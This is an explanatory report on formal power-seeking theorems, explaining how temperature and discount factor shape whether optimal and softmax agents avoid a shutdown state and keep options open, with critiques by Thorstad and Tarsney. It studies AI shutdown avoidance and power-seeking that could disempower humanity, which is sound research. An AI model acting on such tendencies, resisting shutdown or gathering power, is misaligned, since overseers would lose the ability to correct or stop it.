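# Power-seeking in Boltzmann-rational and maximum-entropy agents: the roles of temperature and discounting

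## What do temperature, discounting and power mean for a decision-making agent?

Power-seeking is an agent's tendency to move into, or stay in, situations from which it could still achieve many different goals. An agent is anything that picks actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a game-playing program, a robot or an idealised decision-maker. Writers including Steve Omohundro, Nick Bostrom and Stuart Russell have argued that highly intelligent machines would seek power almost regardless of their final goals, since resources and continued operation help with most of them. Critics have replied that this worry projects human instincts onto software. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) formalised the dispute mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proving that in many environments most of the goals an agent might have make it optimal to keep a range of options available.

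Their theorems concern agents that always take the best available action, but real systems don't always do so. Two common models describe agents that act partly at random. A Boltzmann-rational agent chooses randomly but is more likely to pick better options. A maximum-entropy agent receives extra reward for acting unpredictably, in addition to the reward for pursuing its goal. How strongly either agent favours keeping its options open depends on the temperature, which sets how random its choices are, and the discount factor, which sets how far ahead it looks.

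### States, rewards and discounting

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process, or MDP. At each time step the agent is in some state s and picks an action a, and the environment moves to a next state with probabilities that depend only on s and a. The agent collects numerical rewards along the way. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) lets the reward depend on the state, the action and the next state, whereas Turner and colleagues attach a reward to each state alone. The simpler version is enough for everything below.

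A policy, written π, is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the sum of all rewards along the agent's path, each one shrunk according to how late it arrives:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. The value of a state under a policy is the return the agent can expect from that state onwards. The Q-value of an action is the return it can expect if it takes that action first and follows the policy afterwards. An optimal policy is one with the highest possible value, and Q* denotes its Q-values. There may be several optimal policies, but they all share the same Q*. The Q* of an action equals the immediate reward plus γ times the average, over possible next states, of the highest Q* available in each. Q* is therefore calculated as if every later choice will be optimal, which suits an optimal agent but fits less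 well for one that samples its actions from a probability distribution.

Discounting keeps the return finite when the agent runs forever, and it favours rewards that come soon (Murphy, *Reinforcement Learning*, 2024). With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. At γ = 0, the agent considers only its immediate reward. As γ approaches 1, the agent becomes "more far-sighted" (*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, 2025).

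The discount factor γ can also be read as a chance of survival. In *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019), γ is the probability that an episode continues for another step, given a constant and known hazard. *Bridging Control, Inference, Transport, and Thermodynamics* (2026) gives the agent an independent probability of 1−γ at every step of permanently entering a "death" state with no reward. The agent then survives about 1/(1−γ) steps on average, which is the usual rule of thumb for its planning horizon. This is 10 steps at γ = 0.9 and 100 steps at γ = 0.99. In Murphy's example, each step takes a tenth of a second, so γ = 0.95 gives a horizon of two seconds.

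This horizon is not a sharp cutoff, however. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives a more exact measure, the ε-effective horizon, which is the number of steps needed to include all but a fraction ε of the total weight. For ordinary discounting, this is log ε divided by log γ, rounded up. At γ = 0.99, the first 100 steps omit about 37 per cent of the weight, and it takes 459 steps to omit only 1 per cent. Nothing in nature fixes the length of the horizon, either. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* observes that a designer who discounts because the agent's lifetime is unknown only introduces a new arbitrary time scale, 1/(1−γ).

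The "death" in this survival reading is different from the shutdown discussed in relation to power. The discounting hazard is the same in every state, and no action changes it. Shutdown is a particular state of the environment, and the agent's actions affect whether it gets there. A low discount factor does not change the probability that a given action leads to shutdown. It can still make shutdown more likely by changing which actions the agent chooses, because the agent gives less weight to anything beyond the next few steps, including what it would lose by being shut down.

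### Softmax choice and temperature

An optimal agent is brittle in one respect. If two actions are worth 5.0 and 4.9 it always takes the first, and if the second rises to 5.1 it switches completely. Softmax choice removes the jump. Suppose an agent faces a list of options with utilities u₁, u₂ and so on. It picks option i with probability

P(i) = exp(uᵢ/α) / [exp(u₁/α) + exp(u₂/α) + …]

where α > 0 is the temperature. The formula and its name come from physics, where the Boltzmann distribution describes how heat spreads particles over states of different energy. As α falls towards 0, all the probability gathers on the best option and the agent becomes optimal. As α grows without limit the utilities cease to matter, and every option on the list becomes equally likely. Many authors prefer the inverse temperature, β = 1/α, which runs the other way: high β means nearly optimal.

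A softmax agent errs mostly when its options are close in value, so that a mistake loses little. Murphy illustrates this with a small table. At a temperature of 1, an agent choosing between actions worth 4 and 6 takes the better one 88 per cent of the time. With actions worth 4.9 and 5.1, the figure drops to 55 per cent, and with actions worth 1 and 9, the agent is almost certain to take the better one. The table compares this with a cruder rule, ε-greedy, under which the agent takes the best action except for a fixed share of random picks. That rule gives the better action 95 per cent of the time in all three cases.

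The odds of choosing option i over option j are exp((uᵢ − uⱼ)/α), so they depend only on the difference in utility divided by the temperature α. Multiplying both the rewards and the temperature by ten leaves the agent's behaviour unchanged. Pitis (2026) concludes in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* that any claim about the right temperature is vacuous until someone fixes the scale of the rewards. A "high temperature" is therefore one that is high relative to the differences in value between the options.

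The same odds formula also matters for open options, because it makes the odds between two options independent of what else is on the list. Decision theorists call this property independence of irrelevant alternatives. It means that adding an option reduces the probability of all the others by the same proportion, even if the new option duplicates one of them. Pitis gives the example of a language model choosing among eleven equally good replies, ten of which are paraphrases of each other. Softmax gives the ten paraphrases a combined probability of about 91 per cent and the one distinct reply about 9 per cent. A softmax agent's choices therefore depend on how many entries the list contains, which depends on how the modeller has divided up the possibilities.

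One reason to model an agent this way is that its capacity to deliberate is limited. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega, Braun and colleagues, 2015) describes an agent with too many candidate policies to examine them all. The agent draws candidates at random, applies a partly random test to each, and accepts the first one that passes. A higher inverse temperature makes the test stricter. In a simulation with a million policies, the number of candidates the agent had to inspect rose roughly in proportion to the inverse temperature, while each further increase added less utility. On this view, temperature measures how little search the agent can do, and an agent with a higher temperature accepts a policy sooner.

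### Three agents that share a name

The softmax formula takes a list of options and a utility for each. For decisions with many steps, the literature contains at least three ways to define these inputs, all called "Boltzmann" or "soft".

An outcome-level softmax agent lists whole outcomes or plans and draws one with probability proportional to exp(utility/α). Turner and Tadepalli (2022) use "Boltzmann rationality" in this sense in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*. Their running example is a simplified Pac-Man game with three possible endings: a nearby ghost kills Pac-Man, he eats a cherry, or he eats an apple. The agent scores the endings, draws one, and takes the actions that lead to it. This form comes from choice theory in psychology and economics, where Duncan Luce in 1959 derived the softmax rule for a single choice from a list.

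A step-level softmax agent samples a new action in every state, choosing each available action with probability proportional to exp(βQ*). Skalse and colleagues reserve the term "Boltzmann-rational" for this agent. They write its formula with the optimal advantage, which is Q* minus the optimal value of the state. This gives the same probabilities, because the subtracted term is the same for every action and cancels. The rule serves mainly as a model of human behaviour. Researchers who try to infer a person's goals from their actions must allow for mistakes, and it seems reasonable to assume that serious mistakes are rarer than trivial ones. However, the agent scores each action as if all its later choices would be optimal, even though it will sample those too.

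The entropy-regularised or maximum-entropy policy starts from a changed objective. Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is: it is 0 when the agent is certain to take one action and log n when it is equally likely to take any of n. At each step the designer adds α times the entropy of the agent's action probabilities to the reward, and discounts the sum in the usual way:

expected total of γᵗ × [rₜ + α × entropy of the action choice at step t]

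This additional term is the entropy bonus, used in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from reward. *Improving Sample Efficiency in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning from Images* (2019) credits it to Brian Ziebart and colleagues in 2008 and says it is meant to improve exploration and robustness to noise. The policy that maximises the new objective is also a softmax at every state, but it uses "soft" Q-values, which include the bonuses the agent expects to collect later. The recursion that defines them, the soft Bellman equation, predates its use in machine learning. Pitis traces it to John Rust's 1987 work in econometrics.

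| Agent | What it draws from | What it scores | Name in the literature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-level softmax | all reachable outcomes or plans | utility of the outcome | "Boltzmann rationality" in Turner and Tadepalli |
| Step-level softmax | the actions in the current state | Q*, assuming perfect later choices | "Boltzmann-rational policy" in Skalse and colleagues |
| Entropy-regularised policy | the actions in the current state | soft Q-value, including later entropy bonuses | "Boltzmann policy" in Pitis; "maximal causal entropy policy" in Skalse and colleagues |

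The three agents behave identically if there is only one decision to make and each action leads to its own outcome. All three also approach optimal behaviour as the temperature falls to zero. They differ when one choice leads to further choices, which is the situation in which power-seeking arises. A theorem about a "Boltzmann" agent may therefore hold for one of them and fail for another.

The symbols are also easy to confuse, because papers define them differently. This report uses α for the temperature and β for its inverse, as do Skalse and colleagues and *Entropy Regularized Reinforcement Learning Using Large Deviation Theory* (2021), where the entropy term has a weight of 1/β. Ortega and colleagues use α for the inverse temperature and describe it as the "degree of rationality", so their high α is a low α here. Turner and Tadepalli divide utility by a temperature T in their definition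 but multiply by T in a later formula. Pitis notes that in work on fine-tuning language models, β can be the strength of a penalty that keeps the model close to an earlier version of itself; in that role, β behaves like a temperature. The safest way to tell which convention a formula uses is to check which limit makes the agent optimal.

### Power, and a small environment to study it in

Turner and colleagues adopt the dispositional account of power from philosophy, which defines power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Money is a form of power because it helps with many purposes, and a person who is physically restrained has little power because most purposes are out of reach. Their formal measure, POWER, is how well an agent could do from a given state, averaged over many possible reward functions. An action is power-seeking relative to an alternative if it leads to states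 where the agent has more POWER. This definition doesn't require ambition or hostility, since an agent may pass through a powerful state on the way to a modest goal.

Staying operational usually helps preserve power in this sense because an agent can do nothing once it is switched off. In Turner and Tadepalli's Pac-Man game, going left leads to death by the ghost and only one ending, while going right keeps both the cherry and the apple within reach. Turner and colleagues describe the choice as "live and keep some options open" against "die and keep no options open". The claim that survival brings power is about a broad range of goals. A reward function could reward only being dead, and if that were the only goal considered, the dead state would count as the most powerful.

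In the two-branch example, the agent starts in a state with two actions. Going left leads to a single final state, L. Going right leads to a middle state, M, where the agent has n actions, each leading to its own final state, F₁ to Fₙ. Every transition is certain. The only action in a final state leads back to that state, so the agent stays there forever and collects its reward at every step. One can think of L as shutdown and M as continued operation with n options left.

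The modeller draws a reward for each of the n + 3 states, independently and uniformly from the numbers between 0 and 1, and the agent knows the rewards before it acts. Murphy, like Skalse and colleagues, follows a common convention that a terminal state gives zero reward, which would build a penalty for shutdown into this example. Here L is as likely to give a high reward as any other final state, so if the agent avoids it, the reason must be the structure of the environment.

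Write R(L) for the reward of state L, and likewise for the rest. The start state's reward is the same whichever way the agent goes, so it drops out of the comparison. The remaining returns are:

- left: γ/(1−γ) × R(L)
- right, then to Fᵢ: γR(M) + γ²/(1−γ) × R(Fᵢ)

The right branch reaches its final state one step later, and the agent receives R(M) in the meantime. An optimal agent compares L with the best of the n final states on the right. A single draw from the uniform distribution averages 1/2, and the better of two draws averages 2/3. The right branch therefore has an advantage that grows with n, provided the agent gives enough weight to later rewards.

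Suppose n = 3 and the rewards are 0.7 at L, 0.2 at M, and 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 at the three final states on the right. At γ = 0.9, going left is worth 6.3 and the three paths to the right are worth 0.99, 4.23 and 7.47, so the optimal agent goes right. At γ = 0.5, going left is worth 0.7 and the best path to the right is worth only 0.55, so the optimal agent goes left. The right is worth less here because the low reward at M weighs more heavily. The optimal choice switches at γ ≈ 0.71.

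We can compare the three random agents on the same rewards, with γ held at 0.9. The outcome-level agent draws from four paths, one to the left and three to the right. It draws from paths rather than complete policies because a complete policy also states what the agent would do at M if it got there, so a list of policies would include the left branch three times. At a temperature of 1, the agents go right with nearly the same probability, which is 0.77 for the outcome-level agent, 0.76 for the step-level agent and 0.77 for the entropy-regularised agent. At a temperature of 10, which exceeds every difference between the returns, the probabilities are 0.72, 0.53 and 0.69. The step-level agent now chooses almost evenly between left and right, while the other two still favour the branch with more options.

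## What has been proved about optimal agents, and how does the discount factor matter?

To calculate the POWER of a state s, Turner and colleagues start from V*(s), the highest return available there. They subtract R(s), because the agent cannot change the state it already occupies. They then average the result over a distribution of reward functions and rescale it:

POWER(s, γ) = (1−γ)/γ × average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

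The factor (1−γ)/γ turns the remaining return into a weighted average of the rewards at future steps. Without this factor, the return would grow without limit as γ approached 1.

In the paper's small example, an agent chooses between a shutdown state and two rooms. If rewards are drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, the shutdown state has a POWER of 1/2, because it has only one future. The right-hand room has a POWER of 2/3, because the agent can stay forever in the better of two states. The same calculation gives 1/2 for L in the two-branch example and n/(n+1) for M, which is 3/4 when n = 3.

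Each final state on the right has a POWER of only 1/2, because the agent can never leave it. An agent that goes right therefore gains POWER at M and gives it up one step later. In his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) compares this to a consumer who earns money in order to spend it.

### How often the open branch is optimal

The POWER of M is 3/4 at every discount factor, but the chance that an optimal agent goes there depends on γ. Write F* for the best of the n final states on the right. Multiplying the returns of both branches by (1−γ)/γ shows that going right is optimal when

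(1−γ)R(M) + γR(F*) > R(L)

The left-hand side is a number between 0 and 1. R(L) is an independent uniform draw, so the chance that it falls below any number x between 0 and 1 is x itself. The probability that going right is optimal is therefore the average of the left-hand side. R(M) averages 1/2 and R(F*) averages n/(n+1), which gives

P(right is optimal) = (1−γ)/2 + γn/(n+1) = 1/2 + γ(n−1)/(2(n+1))

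For n = 3, this probability is 0.5 at γ = 0, 0.625 at γ = 0.5, 0.725 at γ = 0.9 and 0.75 in the limit as γ approaches 1. An agent with γ = 0 compares only R(M) with R(L), so it is equally likely to go to M or L.

Adding options cannot make up for a low discount factor, because the probability stays below (1+γ)/2 however large n becomes. It is about 0.55 with 99 options and γ = 0.1, but 0.65 with two options and γ = 0.9.

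The two ends of this range illustrate more general results. In an early version of their paper, Turner and colleagues proved that in deterministic environments no action is more likely than another to be optimal at γ = 0. Turner adds that this can fail when actions have random effects, because an action that leads randomly to one of two states is less often optimal. At the other end, as γ approaches 1, suppose every path finishes in a terminal state and all states' rewards are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution. The agent's chance of ending in a given set of terminal states then approaches that set's share of all terminal states, which is three out of four in the two-branch example. In a textbook gridworld with eleven states where the agent can stay forever, a sufficiently far-sighted agent avoids any given one of them under 10/11 of reward functions.

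### What "most reward functions" means

Real goals need not have uniform, independent rewards, so the 2021 version of the paper avoids that assumption by using orbits. The orbit of a reward function is the set of all versions obtained by swapping which states get which rewards. A claim holds for "most" reward functions if, in every orbit, at least as many versions support it as contradict it, not counting versions that tie. Turner and colleagues compare this to a vote that the more powerful option can never lose.

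The proof relies on a symmetry, which is easiest to see if we change the two-branch example so that the agent passes through a waiting state K before reaching L, just as it passes through M on the right. Take any reward function that makes going left strictly better. Swap the rewards of K and M, and swap the rewards of L and F₁. The left path and the path to F₁ have now exchanged values, so going right is better. Repeating the swap restores the original rewards, so two different left-favouring versions of the reward function never turn into the same right-favouring one. Therefore, at least half of the versions that are not tied must favour the right.

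This argument requires no assumption about how likely different rewards are, and it holds for every γ. It uses optimality only to determine which branch the agent chooses, which is why later work could extend it to non-optimal agents.

However, the environment must contain the symmetry. Turner and colleagues require that the futures available after one action include a relabelled copy of those available after the other, with the same timing. The original two-branch example fails this test because the agent reaches L immediately but reaches F₁ only after a step at M.

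The six rewards 0, 0.67, 0.89, 0.96, 0.99 and 1 can be assigned to the six states of the n = 3 example in 720 ways. At γ = 0.5, going left is optimal in 396 of them and going right in 324. The agent gives equal weight to R(M) and R(F*) at this discount factor, and when most rewards are close to the maximum, one poor reward at M can cancel the benefit of choosing among three final states. As γ approaches 1, the reward at M stops mattering and the count becomes 540 to 180 in favour of going right. An average over uniform rewards can therefore favour the open branch at a discount factor where some orbits favour shutdown.

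Turner and colleagues prove separate theorems for environments like this one at γ = 1, where the agent maximises its average reward per step over an infinite future. This average depends only on the long-run pattern the agent settles into, such as staying in one state forever or going round a loop. Rewards it collects before settling don't affect the average.

| Result, for most reward functions | What the environment must provide | Discount factor |
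|---|---|---|
| A state with more options has at least as much POWER | Its futures include a relabelled copy of the other state's futures | Every γ |
| An action that keeps more options open is at least as likely to be optimal | The same, and the two actions lead to separate regions | Every γ |
| Optimal agents end up in the larger of two sets of long-run patterns at least as often as in the smaller | The larger set includes a relabelled copy of the smaller, and neither overlaps with the remaining patterns | γ = 1 |
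| Optimal agents tend not to end up in any one terminal state, such as shutdown | Other states are available where the agent could stay forever | γ = 1 |

The broadest conclusion about shutdown thus applies in the far-sighted limit, though some of it carries over to discount factors slightly below 1. POWER changes continuously with γ, so an action that leads to strictly more POWER at γ = 1 also does so when γ is close enough to 1. The 2021 paper left the corresponding question about optimal behaviour to future work. Turner later proved that, for continuous reward distributions, the probability that a set of plans is optimal also varies continuously with γ. Neither result gives a general threshold for judging whether γ = 0.99 is close enough.

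### How far-sightedness changes which states are powerful

The discount factor γ can also change which of two states has more POWER. Turner and colleagues compare a state where the agent chooses immediately between two lasting outcomes with one where it must wait a step and then choose among three. The first state's POWER is 2/3 at every γ, while the second's is 1/2 + γ/4, which is higher only when γ exceeds 2/3.

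Longer delays weaken the attraction further. If a corridor of ℓ steps with no choices leads to a powerful state, the POWER at its entrance is a weighted average of 1/2 and the POWER at the far end, with weight γ^ℓ on the latter. If M, with its three options, is at the end of a ten-step corridor, the POWER at the entrance is about 0.50 at γ = 0.5, 0.59 at γ = 0.9 and 0.73 at γ = 0.99.

Turner analyses both extremes of the discount factor γ. At γ = 0 in a deterministic environment, the most POWER-seeking action leads to the state with the most immediate successors, even if all of them are dead ends. At γ = 1, if the agent can stay where it is, staying is at least as POWER-seeking as any other action, because the agent can still reach everything it could reach before and the delay doesn't reduce the value of doing so. In one of his diagrams, the ranking of two neighbouring states by POWER reverses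 between these extremes. In any finite environment, though, the ranking stops changing once γ is high enough.

A state with more POWER is not always more likely to be optimal to visit. POWER is an average over goals, so a state that is very valuable for a few goals can have high POWER even if other states are better for most goals. In one of Turner's examples, with γ = 0.12 and rewards that tend to be high, the route through the state with less POWER is optimal with probability 0.91.

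Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI showed the effect of γ by calculating POWER for every cell of several gridworlds. The agent could move in four directions or stay put, and each cell's reward was drawn independently from a uniform distribution. On a three-by-three grid, the centre had more POWER than the corners. In a maze at γ = 0.01, POWER was highest at junctions, lower in corridors and lowest at dead ends, and it was about the same at every junction. At γ = 0.99, POWER was concentrated around a few cells near the middle of the maze. Two junctions with the same number of exits differed in POWER because one was at least ten steps from the farthest corner, while the other was within seven steps of every cell. In a larger gridworld of 220 cells, POWER also depended mainly on a cell's immediate surroundings at low γ and on its position in the whole grid at high γ.

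Harris suggests that far-sighted agents might end up competing for these few central cells, but notes that single-agent experiments cannot establish this. Each map sets its colours by its own highest and lowest values, so a strong contrast in colour can represent a small difference in POWER. Turner proved that POWER is equal everywhere at γ = 1 if every state can reach every other. An agent in such a maze can always walk back, so the differences between cells shrink to zero as γ approaches 1. At γ = 0.99, two cells ten steps apart can differ in POWER by less than 0.1. The central cells still stand out in the ranking, but the advantage of reaching them becomes small. For a very far-sighted agent, large differences in POWER require something irreversible, such as shutdown.

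### Thorstad's objection: the theorems prove too little

Much of the interest in these theorems comes from a larger argument, that advanced AI systems would seek power and in doing so permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that they do not support that conclusion. He separates three claims that writers often run together:

- **Goal Realization:** some things, such as power, would help with a wide range of goals.
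- **Goal Pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit:** they would be likely to pursue them to a degree that, if successful, would permanently disempower humanity.

Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank to get it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An argument that agents will cause a catastrophe must therefore show that they would want a great deal of power and would accept terrible harm to others to get it.

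He complains of "premise shifting" because the theorems concern avoiding shutdown, which matters mainly once an agent already has a dangerous goal, and do not show that agents would have such goals. This describes the mathematics fairly. The two-branch example includes no other person, and an agent could go right in order to do something kind. Turner and colleagues present the step from keeping options open to taking resources from others as a conjecture, and say they do not yet formally understand when seeking POWER disempowers other agents.

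Thorstad's Dreamland problem challenges the theorems' reliance on counting states. He replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, such as counting different sheep, which the agent can never leave. If the network is large enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions favour entering it. Either this is true of real agents, and designers have an easy way to make them safe, or sensible agents would regard all the dream states as much the same. If they would, he argues, we never learned much about shutdown by counting states.

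In the two-branch example, the result depends strongly on how the modeller divides up the outcomes. In the limit as γ approaches 1, replacing L with 97 lasting states that have independent rewards lowers the probability that going right is optimal from 3/4 to 3/100. If the 97 states must share one reward, the probability is 3/4 again. The diagram of the environment is therefore not enough to determine whether agents avoid shutdown.

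The right still has the advantage if its outcomes differ in ways that matter to many goals and the outcomes inside Dreamland do not. The argument for keeping options open then depends on a claim about which differences matter to goals, and its defenders have to support that claim separately.

Thorstad also objects that we learn little about any actual agent from a fact about permuted goals, because an actual agent acts on the goals it has. Suppose a person values helping an old woman across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers produces a robber, but it does not follow that the person could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of possible actions greatly increases the number of permutations that favor crime, without making the person any more likely to commit one.

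This is the most serious of his objections. In the two-branch example, an agent that gets a reward of 1 at L and 0 everywhere else goes left at every γ above 0, whatever the other reward functions in its orbit favour. Turner and colleagues give every reward function in an orbit equal weight, but acknowledge that some may be more likely than others in practice and that designers usually try to specify good rewards. They argue that, without further information, we should expect an arbitrary reward function to favour power-seeking. Thorstad thinks we do have further information, because capable agents learn their values from reasonably well-chosen training. The theorems do not settle this disagreement because they do not model how an agent acquires its goals. Turner later came to doubt their relevance to trained systems.

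### Tarsney's defence without discounted rewards

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, develops the same general idea without Markov decision processes. The agent moves through a finite decision tree, where some branches depend on its choices and others on chance. Its utility function can rank the final outcomes in any way, so its goal need not be a sum of discounted rewards. Each strategy gives the agent a lottery, meaning a set of probabilities for the outcomes. A position is more powerful if it makes a wider range of lotteries available.

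Tarsney then asks what a "random agent" would choose. This agent maximises expected utility, and its utility function is drawn at random from a distribution that meets three conditions: swapping outcomes does not change how likely a utility function is, no region of possible utility functions has zero probability, and the agent is almost certain to care about something. He proves different guarantees for four ways in which one position can offer more power than another.

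| How A offers more than B | What the random agent does |
|---|---|
| A includes every lottery available at B, and others | It is more likely to choose A |
| All of B's lotteries lie strictly inside A's range, so A extends it in every direction | It is almost certain to choose A |
| A includes a relabelled copy of B's lotteries, and others | It is at least as likely to choose A |
| A relabelled copy of B's lotteries lies strictly inside A's range | It is more likely to choose A |

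The guarantees in the top two rows do not depend on counting permutations, so Dreamland does not weaken them. An agent that can still do everything it could do before has lost nothing, whatever its goals are. If A extends the range in every direction, the agent will also accept some small risk of a bad outcome to get there, which is a stronger result than power merely being useful.

But few real choices qualify. In the two-branch example, L is not available on the right, so neither relation applies. The right branch contains a relabelled copy of the left, but this guarantees only that the random agent is at least as likely to go right as left. If the agent ranks the four final outcomes without ties and all rankings are equally likely, it goes right with probability 3/4.

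Tarsney suggests that survival usually satisfies the stronger condition, since an agent that stays active could often produce the same result as its own destruction by doing nothing. Adding an action from M to L makes every outcome on the left branch available on the right as well. The random agent is then indifferent in the quarter of cases where L is its favourite outcome. If it chooses at random in those cases, its overall probability of going right is 7/8.

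That calculation leaves out time. For a discounting agent, reaching L now and reaching L after a step at M are different outcomes with different returns, so the right branch no longer contains an exact copy of the left. The symmetry between outcomes also fails, because every return on the right includes the same reward at M. This is how shutdown could be optimal for most of an orbit at γ = 0.5. Tarsney allows a much wider range of goals than discounted reward, but he assumes complete ignorance of the agent's utilities, which does not fit an agent whose utilities are known to come from discounting.

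He also acknowledges that no ranking of all positions by power can predict what random agents will prefer in every case. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes and an agent has two options. The first lets it rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. The second lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/4, leaving the other nine at 1/12 each. An agent that is happy with everything except one disaster prefers the first option, which gives it an expected utility of 1 instead of 11/12. An agent that wants only one particular outcome prefers the second, which gives it an expected utility of 1/4 instead of 1/9. Which option offers more useful power therefore depends on the kinds of goals agents tend to have.

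The uncertainty matters less when an agent has a realistic chance of gaining near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Tarsney argues that most expected-utility maximisers would find such power tempting unless their prospects were already very good or the attempt required great sacrifices. He expects the theorems to predict much less in a world of many competing agents, where seeking power is risky and rules out other desirable options.

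An agent can have near-absolute power without taking power from anyone else. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, each willing to accept any topping another proposes, so each has absolute power over the order. Agents compete for power when they want different things and will not give way. Tarsney leaves open how often this leads an agent to disempower others.

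## Do agents that choose by softmax inherit these results?

The swapping argument for optimal agents extends to any agent whose choices follow the rewards when they are swapped. Turner and Tadepalli developed this idea into a general theorem, which covers outcome-level softmax agents at every positive temperature. The result also holds for step-level softmax agents making a single choice between two actions, but over a series of choices their mistakes can reverse it.

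### Retargetability

Turner and Tadepalli consider a decision procedure whose choices depend on a goal parameter, a list of numbers such as the utilities of the outcomes. Let A and B be two sets of outcomes. The procedure is retargetable from A to B if there is a fixed permutation of the parameter that makes the agent more likely to choose from B than from A whenever it was originally more likely to choose from A.

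Retargetability doesn't require intelligence. In one of their examples, a rule reads a number from 1 to 6 and chooses A if the number is 1 and B otherwise. Swapping 1 with any other number moves the choice from A to B, so the rule is retargetable. A rule that always chooses A is not retargetable, because changing the number never changes its choice.

The number rule has five swaps that work, and B wins for five of the six numbers. The main theorem generalises this count. Suppose n permutations each move the choice from A to B, and no two of them ever produce the same new goal. Then each goal that favours A has n goals of its own that favour B, so every orbit contains at least n times as many goals favouring B as favouring A. If we leave out ties, B wins for at least n/(n+1) of the goals in each orbit.

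The earlier theorems for optimal agents guaranteed only that B would win at least as often as A. The same work conjectured that a branch with 500 times as many options would be better for at least 500 times as many reward functions, and Turner and Tadepalli later proved this.

### Softmax over outcomes

To apply the theorem to a particular environment, we need to find the permutations. Turner and Tadepalli say that B contains n copies of A if n different swaps of outcomes each turn A into a separate part of B. Each swap must leave the other copies and the full list of options unchanged. In their Pac-Man game, A contains only death by the ghost, and B contains the cherry and the apple. B therefore contains two copies of A, since we can swap death with either fruit.

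Suppose a softmax agent is more likely to choose from A than from B under some utility function. Softmax probabilities depend only on utilities, so swapping the utilities of A with those of one of its copies in B also swaps their probabilities. The copy now has the probability A had, and A has the copy's smaller one. B is at least as likely as any part of it, so the agent now favours B. Different swaps give the high probability to different copies, so each swap produces a different utility function. At any positive temperature, there are therefore n utility functions under which the agent favours B for every one under which it favours A.

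The argument would also work for any other rule that depends only on the expected utilities of the options. Turner and Tadepalli list several, including taking the best of k randomly drawn options and minimising utility. An agent that minimises utility also keeps Pac-Man alive for most versions of a utility function, because the worst ending is more often a fruit than death. The "tendency" in their theorem therefore describes how many goals lead to a choice, and an agent can show it without valuing survival or being good at achieving anything.

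Having more options on one side does not guarantee the result. Suppose Pac-Man can still choose certain death, but going right offers two gambles. One gives a 70 per cent chance of the cherry and a 30 per cent chance of the apple, and the other reverses these chances. Neither gamble is a copy of a certain outcome. If the three utilities are 10, 9 and 0, a softmax agent with α = 1 favours death in four of the six permutations, because both gambles then risk the outcome worth 0.

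The two-branch example has a similar problem if the agent discounts, because of the extra step at M. With the six rewards from earlier and γ = 0.5, an outcome-level softmax agent with a very low temperature favours the left in the same 396 of the 720 assignments as the optimal agent. But at any temperature above about 0.91, it favours the right in all 720, because three of the four paths go right and no two returns differ by more than 1. Randomness therefore creates a tendency towards the open branch that the optimal agent doesn't have.

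### What temperature changes

The Pac-Man game shows the effect of temperature more clearly. Turner and Tadepalli give the three endings utilities of 10, 5 and 0 and calculate the softmax probabilities for all six permutations at a temperature of 1. Death is worth 10 in two permutations, 5 in two and 0 in two. The table extends their calculation to higher temperatures.

| Temperature α | Survival if death is worth 10 | Survival if death is worth 5 | Survival if death is worth 0 | Permutations favouring survival | Average survival |
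|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.007 | 0.993 | 1.000 | 4 of 6 | 2/3 |
| 5 | 0.335 | 0.755 | 0.910 | 4 of 6 | 2/3 |
| 10 | 0.494 | 0.693 | 0.814 | 4 of 6 | 2/3 |
| 20 | 0.581 | 0.673 | 0.746 | 6 of 6 | 2/3 |
| 100 | 0.650 | 0.667 | 0.683 | 6 of 6 | 2/3 |

At a temperature of 1, the agent almost always gets the ending it values most, so it survives under four permutations and dies under two. At 20, it probably survives even if it values death most. The change happens when death at utility 10 is exactly as likely as the two fruits together:

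exp(10/α) = exp(5/α) + 1

This gives α ≈ 10.4. Above that temperature, all six permutations favour survival.

Across the orbit, the average probability of survival is two-thirds at every temperature. Each ending takes each of the three utilities equally often, and softmax distinguishes endings only by their utilities, so each ending receives a third of the total probability. Two of the three endings require survival. A maximiser, a minimiser and an agent that picks endings at random would all give the same average. Temperature affects how much the probability of survival varies between goals. At low temperatures it is close to one for some goals and close to zero for others, while at high temperatures it is close to two-thirds for all of them.

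The more surviving endings there are, the lower the temperature above which the agent is more likely to survive than die, whatever its goal. With n surviving endings, one death, and a difference of Δ between the highest and lowest utilities, any temperature above Δ/ln n is enough. Suppose there are 1,000 surviving endings, each worth 0, and death is worth 10. At a temperature of 2, the agent survives with probability 0.87, although death is the only ending it values.

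The last example bears on Thorstad's objection that permuted goals reveal little about an actual agent, because here the agent survives under its actual goal, without any permutation. But it survives only because 1,000 of the 1,001 entries on its list involve surviving. Since surviving reduces its expected utility, it would be odd to say the agent seeks power for the sake of its goal. The result gives us reason to expect survival from an agent that really does draw from such a list, but it doesn't show whether any realistic agent does.

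Softmax is sensitive to duplicate options, which can also distort the result. *LESS is More* (2020) discusses this sensitivity in connection with models of human behaviour for robotics. Suppose the modeller lists death twice, once for each of two ghosts, and both entries always have the same utility. This does not affect an optimal agent, but the softmax agent's average survival probability now depends on temperature, falling from 2/3 when α is close to 0 to 1/2 when α is very high. The average in the table is therefore constant only if the list contains each ending once and the agent can reach each ending with certainty.

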